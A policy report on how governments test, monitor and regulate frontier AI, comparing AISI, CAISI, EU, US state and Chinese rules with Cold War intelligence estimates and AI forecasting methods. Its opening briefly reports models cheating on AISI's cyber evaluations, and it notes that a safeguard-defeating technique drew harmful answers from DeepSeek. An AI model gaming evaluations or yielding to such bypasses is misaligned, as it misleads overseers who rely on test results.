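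The faster rate is uncertain because AISI describes its set of hacking tasks as narrow, and in July it reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. But the acceleration is unlikely to be only an effect of how AISI calculates horizons, because results from its cyber ranges also suggest faster progress. In the December report, models rarely got past the first stage of a simulated attack on a network. By the end of April, two models had completed one of AISI's multi-step attacks from beginning to end.

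The revisions also support Whittlestone and Clark's proposal for standing measurement. AISI's December report covered models released up to October 2025, and its main cyber estimate was out of date within about half a year.

### How the US centre lost its public role

The United States at first relied partly on compulsory reports. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to share safety data on advanced systems with the federal government. President Trump repealed it within hours of taking office in January 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The Commerce Department kept its testing institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Its duties stayed mostly the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. The repeal of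 Biden's order left the federal government relying on voluntary agreements.

CAISI published some detailed results under its new name. It compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. When testers used a common technique for defeating safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Companies could use that figure when choosing a model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the study to announce that "American AI dominates", so publishing results did not guarantee that they would be kept separate from politics either.

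On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, because if a model refuses to help with an attack, testers can't tell whether it could have. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated older agreements, so all five major American developers were now taking part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

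The announcement was gone from the department's website within a week, Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). In June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out a new presidential order on AI, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing models internally, so the government could still learn what the models could do, but the public, state officials and most companies could not find out from CAISI.

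The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed the director, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took the job, and his successor left after a few months. By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It still had no permanent director, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

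CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan, which brings CAISI's total this year to $15 million. It puts AISI's funding at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply that AISI has $80–90 million. AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, although nearly all the leading developers are American.

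### The secret testing framework

The June order, Executive Order 14409, gave the main role in testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), several agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order does not authorise compulsory licences or approvals.

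An earlier draft set the window at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. In the hacking example, if trusted partners got the model in May, a 30-day window would open in April and a 90-day window in early February, both after internal use had begun. The order also defines covered models only by hacking ability, so a model that was dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking could fall outside it.

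The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but refused to disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still unpublished in mid-October. One open question was whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). If it does, AISI could lose early access to the models it most needs to test.

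Some secrecy is justified because adversaries could use a public benchmark to work out which attacks the government can and can't detect. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts this but objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Developers without security clearance might not even learn how their own model scored.

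The government could also keep the tests secret and publish the threshold. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export controls have worked like this for decades. Officials published the encryption key length or computer speed at which the rules applied, but kept their assessment methods classified. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because hacking ability has no unit as simple as the number of bits in a key. The nearest equivalent would be a time horizon in hours, but different testers get quite different horizons for the same model.

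The NSA also both sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside the government can catch mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money. Agencies would still make the final decision. Involving the centres would add time to a review that may last only 30 days, but it would not require publishing any secret information.

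The framework is voluntary, so developers can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warns that officials could define covered models too narrowly or have too little time to find problems. By contrast, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that no developer can safely refuse after the government used export controls against two Anthropic models in June. Both concerns could be right, since large American companies may feel forced to take part while smaller or foreign developers stay away.

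### Should the testers report to the White House?

In autumn 2026, officials asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two unnamed former government officials cited by the Associated Press. A month earlier, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters story published by CNA, relayed a news report that three senior CAISSI officials would move there. A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

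Supporters think the move could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point, because the centre's main weakness was that its findings had little influence. It seems to have tested one of the two Anthropic models days before the June decision, but Transformer found little sign that the results influenced it. Neither federal officials nor the companies are legally required to consider the centre's findings. Staff who work beside the president's advisers are at least more likely to be present when those advisers make decisions.

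Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to suit the AI industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, quoted by the Associated Press, also expects national security to displace consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. So far no public evidence shows that anyone has altered a result, but because CAISI no longer publishes, outsiders couldn't tell if someone had.

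A testing body can be close to political leaders and still publish. AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and AISI continues to release results, including embarrassing ones about its own security. CAISI's failure to publish its test results is therefore more objectionable than its reporting to the White House. That reporting would do much less harm if CAISI published even a short unclassified summary of each test.

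A law could also protect the centre from sudden changes. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, would write CAISSI's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. That would be less than a quarter of AISI's funding, and the centre still could not make developers hand over their models.

### What the laws require

Developers do have legal duties to report in the EU and California, and New York's will begin in January 2027. The main duties are these:

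| Law | Who must report | What and to whom | When | In force? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Notice that the model exists, to the European Commission | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it | Yes, since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act | The same developers | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Yes, since August 2025 |
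| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | A transparency report, to the public | By the time they release a new model | Yes, since January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | The same developers | Critical safety incidents, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days | Yes, since January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Those that also have annual revenue above $500 million | A summary of catastrophic risks from internal use, to the same office | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Yes, since January 2026 |
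| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours | No, from January 2027 |

California also requires developers to alert an authority such as the police within 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois' SB 315 covers frontier developers too, so a company may have to follow several state laws with different deadlines.

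The EU's notice is the only one of these duties that can apply before a model exists. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so they usually know early that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP. In the hacking example, the Commission could learn about the model in the autumn, before the company finished it. Like someone watching the data centre, it would know little about the model except that it was large, but it would know which company was training it and would not have to estimate the compute.

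The company finishes its model in January, so the quarterly summary required by California's rule on internal use should reach the state by about April, a month before release. This partly closes the gap that *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes. But the company writes the summary and assesses the risk itself, and California has no equivalent of AISI to check whether the model's time horizon really is eight hours.

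Whether a company must report a theft like the one in February depends on how the rules define an incident. California counts stolen model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury. If the thieves just kept the model, California would not require the company to report the theft. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, is stricter. Signatories promise to submit an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach, including stolen weights, within five days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta has refused.

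California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, and it can also evaluate a model itself if a developer's documents are not enough. In law, at least, the EU is the only one of these governments that can compel both reports and testing.

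Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. De Mooy describes one proposal, the AI Incident Reporting Act, that would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders when it received a report of a serious incident. After the November elections, Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, saw signs that mandatory incident reporting might win support from both parties, though he was less sure of this than of support for some other measures. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

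### China's filing system

China requires both testing and registration before release, but mainly to control the content that models produce. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, they apply to a provincial office of the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The provincial office reviews the application and may test the service before national officials decide.

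A 2024 technical standard, which later became the basis of a national one, lists 31 risks. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", and others include discrimination and infringement of privacy. A company must have a bank of at least 2,000 questions and test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. In further tests, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer, so a company can't pass by building a chatbot that refuses everything.

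The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 three months later. It publishes the names of registered services but not their test results. The system gives Chinese officials a good list of public AI products, which neither the British nor the US government has. Officials learn less from it about frontier capabilities, because a high pass rate on political questions does not measure a model's hacking ability. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public, so internal use is a gap in China as well.

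The 2025 version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework does cover more extreme dangers, such as loss of control over AI and AI help with weapons, and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has published its own tests of frontier risks. But there is little public evidence that the Chinese government routinely tests unreleased models for these dangers, as AISI does, though it may do so in secret.

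Foreign governments can learn about many Chinese models more easily because the developers publish the weights, so anyone can run them. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it was worse at hacking than the leading American models. AISI also found that two other recent Chinese open models performed like closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Tests of American models before release therefore also give a rough forecast of how capable freely downloadable models will be less than a year later.

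### The Office of Technology Assessment

From 1972 to 1995, the US Congress had its own office of experts on new technology, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Its legal mandate was to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the office and could demand documents by subpoena, a power that neither AISI nor CAISI has.

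Congressional committees requested most of the studies. If OTA's board approved a study, the staff assembled a panel of outside experts and interested parties, wrote a draft and sent it out for review. The final report set out options and their likely effects, and usually left the choice to Congress. OTA produced about 750 reports and other publications on subjects from nuclear war to genetic testing. Its 1983 review of lie detectors found little scientific support for using them to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from doing so.

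In 1984 OTA published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter on President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles from space. Carter concluded that the chance of a near-perfect defence was too remote to base national policy on. The Pentagon demanded that OTA withdraw the paper. OTA asked outside experts to review it and stood by it, but some conservatives continued to see the office as politically biased and hostile to the plan.

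Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut government, and they wanted to start with Congress's own budget. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cost about $22 million a year, roughly 1% of what Congress spent on itself and its support agencies. Amo Houghton, a Republican from New York, led a campaign to save OTA and won a vote in the House. But the final budget gave the office money only to shut down, and it closed in September 1995. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could revive the office by funding it.

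Critics argued that OTA duplicated the work of the Congressional Research Service, the Government Accountability Office and the National Academies, and that it was too slow. Many of its studies took 18 months or more, and members of Congress often had to vote before the studies were ready. Slowness is a stronger objection for AI. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete would grow about 14-fold during an 18-month study. An office working at OTA's pace could explain what a technology means for hospitals or the labour market, but it would need up-to-date measurements from someone else.

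OTA's defenders reply that the other bodies did different work. The Congressional Research Service mostly summarises existing knowledge, and the Government Accountability Office mainly audits. OTA combined technical analysis with an understanding of what a committee could do. Its defenders also say it saved far more than it cost, for example by finding problems in the Social Security Administration's plans to buy computers. These savings are hard to verify, because nobody knows what Congress would have done without the advice.

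The political scientist Bruce Bimber also argues in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that experts who work for a president are pressed to support one side, while OTA served rival parties and many committees, so it had good reason to stay neutral. If it had favoured one of them, it would have lost the others' support. This is a serious argument against having CAISI's staff report only to the White House. But neutrality did not save OTA, since an office that takes no side may have few members of Congress willing to fight for it.

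Congress has since rebuilt part of what it lost. The Government Accountability Office began doing technology assessments in 2002 and set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. That year the National Academy of Public Administration advised Congress to strengthen existing agencies instead of reviving OTA, and an attempt in the House to restore OTA's funding failed. Expanding the GAO team would probably be quicker than starting a new office. But Executive Order 14409 gives the team no role in the government's tests of frontier models, so Congress would have to secure access to the results before its experts could explain them.

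## How Western intelligence judged Soviet technology

During the Cold War, the United States and Britain had to judge Soviet weapons without testing them or visiting the places where they were made. Both governments have since declassified many of their estimates, so we can compare what analysts wrote at the time with what the Soviet Union had. Four famous cases show what analysts used in place of evidence when they had very little of it, though they can't show how often intelligence agencies were wrong.

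### The atomic bomb

In October 1946 American analysts, who became part of the new CIA the next year, estimated that the Soviet Union would produce an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they had settled on mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, observes that the estimates became more precise and less accurate as they did more work. The analysts repeated those dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union exploded its first bomb.

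The analysts, many of whom had worked on the American bomb, had hoped to follow the Soviet project through scientific papers. Soviet secrecy made that impossible, so they started from the uranium supply instead. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had very little good ore. The United States and Britain had bought up foreign supplies and were restricting exports of equipment. The analysts had also heard that Soviet leaders were worried about slow progress in the summer of 1947, according to the July 1948 memorandum reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*.

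To estimate when the Soviets could have a bomb, the analysts assumed that the Soviet project would at best move at American speed. In June 1947 they believed the Soviets had at most a small pilot reactor, like the one the Americans had first run in December 1942. The Americans tested their first bomb 31 months after first running that reactor. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit" for a single Soviet bomb.

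The analysts had a better clue and set it aside. In early 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons of calcium a year. Very pure calcium can be used to extract uranium metal from ore, and nobody could think of another use for so much of it. Shipping papers then showed three railway cars of it leaving for a uranium plant near Moscow. The analysts calculated that this much calcium could produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. But the known Soviet uranium reserves could not support a programme that large, and the analysts trusted the reserves figure over the calcium evidence.

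That figure was wrong. By 1946 the Soviets were mining usable uranium in the Urals, and they had learned to exploit poor ore. They also knew that a bomb would work, which the Americans had not known when they started. Spying on the American project saved them another year or two, according to Burr (2009), who edited a collection of the declassified documents. The CIA's analysts did not believe that spying had helped. The first Soviet test came almost four years before the CIA's most probable date and about ten months before its earliest one. British intelligence, which also based its estimate on uranium supplies, had forecast a bomb by January 1951.

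The United States learned of the first Soviet atomic test from a paper filter on a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska on 3 September 1949. Dust on the filter gave 85 radioactive counts a minute, as Northrup and Rock later described in the CIA's classified journal. The Air Force had lowered its alert threshold from 100 counts to 50 only a month earlier. The filter would not have triggered an alert at the old threshold, but a second one from the same plane gave 153 counts and would have. It was the detection network's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111.

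By mid-September the Air Force had flown 92 special flights and collected more than 500 radioactive samples. Several laboratories analysed the debris, the US Navy found traces in rainwater, and British planes collected their own samples. The scientists concluded that the Soviet Union had exploded a plutonium bomb in the last days of August, and President Truman announced it on 23 September.

The CIA's estimates office was slower than the president to accept that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. On 9 September the agency's director gave Truman the CIA's *Report of Surveilance* (1949), which listed an atomic explosion in Asia as the first possible cause of the radioactivity. Eleven days later the estimates office issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Burr attributes this to the office's distance from scientific intelligence work. The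 secrecy around the detection flights probably also contributed.

The director told Congress in October that the CIA had been wrong by only a few months. He was counting from mid-1950, the earliest date in the agency's estimate. A senator then read out the date the agency had considered most probable.

### Sputnik

Estimates of when the Soviet Union could launch a satellite were much better. In a National Intelligence Estimate of December 1955, the US intelligence agencies jointly judged that the Soviets could put a simple satellite into orbit by 1958. In another estimate, in March 1957, they judged that the Soviets could do it that year. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) traces these warnings through declassified documents. The CIA's scientific analysts had at one point put the date slightly too early, judging that a launch was possible in late 1956 or early 1957 if the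 Soviets spared no effort.

Much of the evidence was public. In 1955 the Soviet government announced that it would launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, an international research programme that ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958. Its scientists then discussed the plan at conferences, but their remarks gave different impressions of how soon a launch would come. In April 1956 the programme's lead scientist said the satellites might not be ready in time. In July 1957 another scientist said the first would go up in September or October. On 30 September the CIA reported a third remark, that the satellite was still being tested.

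American spy planes had photographed activity at a new launch site, Tyuratam, but the same type of rocket could carry either a satellite or a nuclear warhead, so the photographs could not show which one the Soviets intended to launch. In July the CIA's director wrote that the evidence was too limited to give even a probability for the launch date.

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957 and announced it, and radio operators around the world picked up its signal. Newspapers and members of Congress accused the CIA of missing the launch.

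Ryan and Keeley conclude that there was no intelligence failure. Both worked for the CIA, which has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the dated estimates they quote support most of it. The CIA's own reviews from the time were more critical. One found that the March 1957 estimate relied more on "educated guesses than on hard facts". Another noted that analysts had said the Soviets could launch a satellite in 1957 but had never predicted that they would. A rival may have an ability for years without using it, so a warning about ability alone gives decision-makers no reason to act this month rather than next year.

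The CIA had told President Eisenhower's administration that whoever launched the first satellite would gain a lot of prestige, but he chose not to race. In 1955 his administration picked a Navy rocket that could not be ready before 1958 over an Army proposal that might have flown a year earlier. He wanted to keep the satellite separate from military missiles, and he hoped a scientific satellite would establish that countries could fly over one another in space. He seems to have understood the technology well but misjudged how the public would react.

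Almost nobody outside the government could have known this. The CIA had briefed a few senior members of Congress, but its records of eight committee briefings on Soviet missiles in 1956 and 1957 don't mention the satellite estimate. After the launch, Eisenhower said that Sputnik did not worry him, but he did not reveal the spy-plane evidence behind his confidence, and few people believed him.

### The missile gap

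Many Americans concluded from Sputnik that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States with a nuclear warhead in about half an hour. American intelligence agencies expected a large force too, though they disagreed about how large. The table gives their estimates of Soviet ICBM launchers before and after new evidence arrived in the summer of 1961:

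| What they estimated, and when | Army and Navy | CIA | Air Force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launchers in mid-1961, estimated in 1960 | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Launchers in 1961, estimated in September 1961 | 10–25 | 10–25 | About 50 |
| Launchers in mid-1963, estimated in 1960 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| Launchers in mid-1963, estimated in September 1961 | 75–125 | 75–125 | About 250 |

The 1960 figures for mid-1961, which come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), rested on very little evidence. In the August 1960 estimate, available in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the agencies acknowledged that they had no direct evidence of how many missiles the Soviets were producing. They also could not positively identify any operational launch site.

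So they tried to work out how many missiles the Soviets would want. They calculated how many it would take to destroy the American bomber bases in one attack, but the answer changed so much with the assumptions that they decided not to rely on it. They then drew up three imaginary Soviet programmes, and each agency said which it found most realistic. In an annex written the following June, the CIA (1961) explained that its bomber estimates had relied mainly on good information about production and military units, while views about Soviet military thinking played a much larger part in the missile figures.

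The Army's intelligence chief objected that the agencies did have direct evidence, because they had looked for missiles and not found them. He argued that discarding this evidence led to "unrealistic over-estimation". A rough calculation supports him. The launch sites that satellites later found seem to have had about eight launchers each, so 150 launchers would have needed about 19 sites. If photographs had covered 30% of the areas where sites were likely, the chance of missing all 19 would have been 0.7^19, or about 0.1%. With three sites, it would have been 34%. But in 1960 nobody knew what a Soviet ICBM site looked like, so analysts could have had a photograph of one without recognising it.

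In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 ICBM launchers. Later accounts put the true number lower, at about four operational launchers in northern Russia and a few pads at the test range. The first Soviet ICBM worked but was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers. In about 1958 Soviet leaders had apparently decided to build only a few and wait for a better one. For their earlier estimate, the agencies had assumed a fairly steady deployment programme, according to a 1961 memorandum published by the State Department.

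Spy planes could not settle the question because each flight covered only a small part of a huge country. Howard Stoertz, who helped write the estimates, said in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986) that analysts needed to see a lot of territory to judge the size of the force. Satellites, which began returning photographs in August 1960, made that possible. A CIA history (1975) also credits secret agents and intercepted communications.

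By September 1961 the agencies had good coverage of just over half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They had found five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes, including two in places nobody had suspected. Many of the suspected places turned out to be empty. Their upper estimate of 25 launchers allowed for sites they still hadn't seen.

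The same evidence confirmed the agencies' earlier estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of which could reach Western Europe. This threat to their allies was larger than the one to their own country, which the agencies had badly misjudged.

By then the alarm had affected American politics. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960 and won. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) says the estimates contributed to the crisis but didn't cause it. It blames the impression the Soviet successes of 1957 made on everyone, including the estimators. Later in the 1960s the agencies tended to err in the other direction. They underestimated how much the Soviet Union would sacrifice to match American missiles, according to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*.

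### The biological weapons programme

Western governments took much longer to find out about Soviet biological weapons. In the early 1950s the CIA had no information on whether the Soviet Union was producing or storing them, but thought the Soviets could probably mass-produce them. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. By the 1980s the US government was publicly accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty, but Western agencies had little idea of the programme's size and knew almost nothing about its largest part.

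Their strongest evidence was an anthrax outbreak that killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in April and May 1979. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory there, while Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Either was possible, since people can catch anthrax from the meat of infected livestock. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the US government on biological weapons, considered the Soviet account plausible for years.

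In fact, the Soviet government had greatly expanded its programme soon after signing the treaty. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that developed vaccines and medicines. It did produce some, which made the cover more convincing, but its main job was to turn diseases such as plague, anthrax and smallpox into weapons. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, said that Biopreparat employed more than 30,000 people at its height, about half the Soviet programme's staff.

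Britain learned about Biopreparat in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected during a trip to Paris. British and American leaders confronted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 a joint team of experts visited four Biopreparat sites. They saw equipment for testing germs as aerosols, but their hosts insisted the work was defensive. Alibek, who had been much more senior than Pasechnik, defected to the United States in 1992 and described the programme. That year President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the programme had existed and that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

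Meselson then took a team to Sverdlovsk. They interviewed victims' families and mapped where each victim had been in early April 1979. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military laboratory, and livestock had died further along the same line. The strip matched the direction of the wind on 2 April. The team's findings, published in 1994, settled a 15-year argument. Foreign scientists would have settled it in 1979 if they had been able to interview the families then.

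Defectors' accounts are harder to check than radioactive dust. Defectors mainly know their own part of an organisation, and they may exaggerate to seem more useful. Other specialists doubt some of Alibek's claims about particular weapons. But he and Pasechnik agreed on Biopreparat's purpose, and what the visiting experts saw was consistent with their accounts, so the main facts are not in serious dispute.

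### How assumptions replaced evidence

In all four cases, analysts lacked access, which made their estimates uncertain, and the direction of their errors depended on what they assumed instead. They expected the bomb later than it came and predicted far too many missiles, but they were nearly right about Sputnik.

Western analysts often assumed that the Soviet Union would do what the United States had done, or what it would do in the same position. Intelligence officers call this mistake mirror-imaging. The Americans had used rich ore for their bomb, so American analysts thought poor ore would hold the Soviets back. They also expected the Soviet Union to deploy its first working ICBM in quantity. President Nixon had given up biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for them, and some Western officials found it hard to believe the Soviets would invest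 so heavily in them.

The missile estimates also matched the interests of the agencies that made them. The Air Force operated the American bombers and ICBMs, and a large Soviet force was a good argument for buying more. The Army and Navy competed with it for money. The Air Force's estimate was the highest in every row of the table, and the Army and Navy had the lowest in 1960. This doesn't prove that anyone was dishonest. The Air Force argued openly that Soviet leaders wanted military superiority and would build whatever it took. When there is little evidence, people can sincerely reach very different numbers, and an organisation has little reason to question a number that suits it. A minister who sees such estimates should ask what each agency would gain if its figure were accepted.

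Even a good photograph of one of Biopreparat's institutes would not have been enough to see through its civilian cover, because a tank for growing bacteria looks much the same whether the product will be a vaccine or a weapon. Tracking AI is more like tracking Biopreparat than tracking the bomb, since a satellite image of a data centre doesn't show what its owner uses it for.

### What physical detection added

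The filter on the weather plane worked because an atomic explosion leaves a mixture of radioactive materials that no natural process produces. The scientists who analysed the debris didn't need to know how much uranium the Soviets had, whether spies had helped them or what Stalin wanted, so the assumptions that had misled the estimates office didn't affect the result. Several laboratories could also test the same debris independently, whereas three agencies that disagreed about Soviet strategy had no experiment that could show which was right.

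The Air Force could also tolerate many false alarms from the network, because a detection led only to more flights and laboratory tests. It could therefore set the threshold low. If officials had put the armed forces on alert after each of the 111 earlier detections, they would soon have switched the network off.

The agencies still needed forecasts, even when they could detect Soviet weapons. The air samples proved that the Soviet Union had a bomb only after it had exploded one, so they gave no time to prepare. Satellite photographs gave more warning of missiles because launch sites took well over a year to build. In September 1961 the agencies expected to see any major new construction programme before the missiles were ready. But the photographs could not show what Soviet leaders would decide to build next, and the Air Force still forecast twice as many launchers for 1963 as the other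 agencies did.

The closest equivalent for AI is a direct test like AISI's, but AISI needs the developer's permission, while the weather plane could sample the air over the Pacific without Soviet permission.

The Air Force also had to build its network before most experts thought there was anything to detect. Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, ordered the work in September 1947, and regular flights had begun by spring 1949. The Air Force struggled to fund the programme throughout. It asked for $30 million for the first year of research, but a Pentagon board cut this to $12 million and then to $6 million. On 12 September 1949, while laboratories were analysing the Soviet debris, an advisory panel recommended further cuts. The board approved them within days, and the Air Force had to persuade the board's chairman to reverse the order.

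## Expert panels and forecasts of AI

The American agencies that overestimated the Soviet missile force had almost no direct evidence. People who forecast AI have more to go on, because they can follow benchmark scores and spending from month to month. They also publish most of their forecasts, so anyone can check them later. These are the main methods:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
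| --- | --- | --- |
| One reviewer | Papers and conversations with researchers | A verdict on a whole field |
| Large survey | One set of answers from each of many researchers | A spread of dates and probabilities |
| Standing panel | The same people's answers, every month or so | Forecasts that show how opinions change |
| Tournament or platform | Forecasts from volunteers or selected people, scored afterwards | A combined probability or date |
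| Compute-based model | Guesses at how much compute a capability needs, and growth rates | A probability for each year |
| Scenario | Its authors' judgement, sometimes with a model | A dated story |
| Consensus report | Published research | What experts agree and disagree about, usually without dates |

### One reviewer's verdict

In the late 1950s Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost 40. By the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and it asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician best known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's opinion of the field. He spent two months reading the literature and consulting researchers, and the council published his report in 1973.

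Lighthill divided AI into automation of practical tasks, computer models of the brain, and the building of general-purpose robots, which was supposed to connect the other two. He saw a future for the first two but thought the robot work had not delivered what researchers promised. The best chess programs still played like good club amateurs after 25 years of effort. His main technical argument was that the number of possibilities a program has to search grows exponentially as it looks further ahead. If every move in a game allows 30 replies, looking four moves ahead means checking 810,000 sequences, and eight moves ahead means 656 billion.

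The council cut its support for AI, and for most of the next decade only a few British universities did much work on it. In 1983 the government started the £350 million Alvey programme for computing research, including AI, largely because it feared Japanese competition.

Lighthill was right that useful general-purpose robots were a long way off, but he was too pessimistic about search, since faster computers and better methods eventually produced a chess champion. His method was worse than his conclusions, because he gave no probabilities and so nobody could score his forecasts. The council also had no plan to repeat the exercise when the evidence changed, and the historian Jon Agar later found that it had steered the supposedly independent report in advance. Lighthill also persuaded the council to cut funding, which helped make his forecast come true in Britain.

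### Two dates from one survey

Surveying thousands of people avoids relying on one person's judgement. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The same survey gave a 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2116, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

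These dates should be almost the same, because occupations are made up of tasks and machines that were better at every task could also do every occupation. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review for the US research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines. But respondents were told to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. Most of the 69-year gap therefore probably comes from the wording. Respondents may have pictured something short and self-contained when they read "task", and a surgeon or a head teacher when they read "occupation".

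Forecasts also depend on whether researchers ask for the year in which an event becomes 50% likely or for the probability that it happens by a given year. Sarma and colleagues note that such differences in framing can move the answer by ten to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. A minister could quote 2116 to justify doing nothing or 2047 to justify acting, and cite the same researchers for either date.

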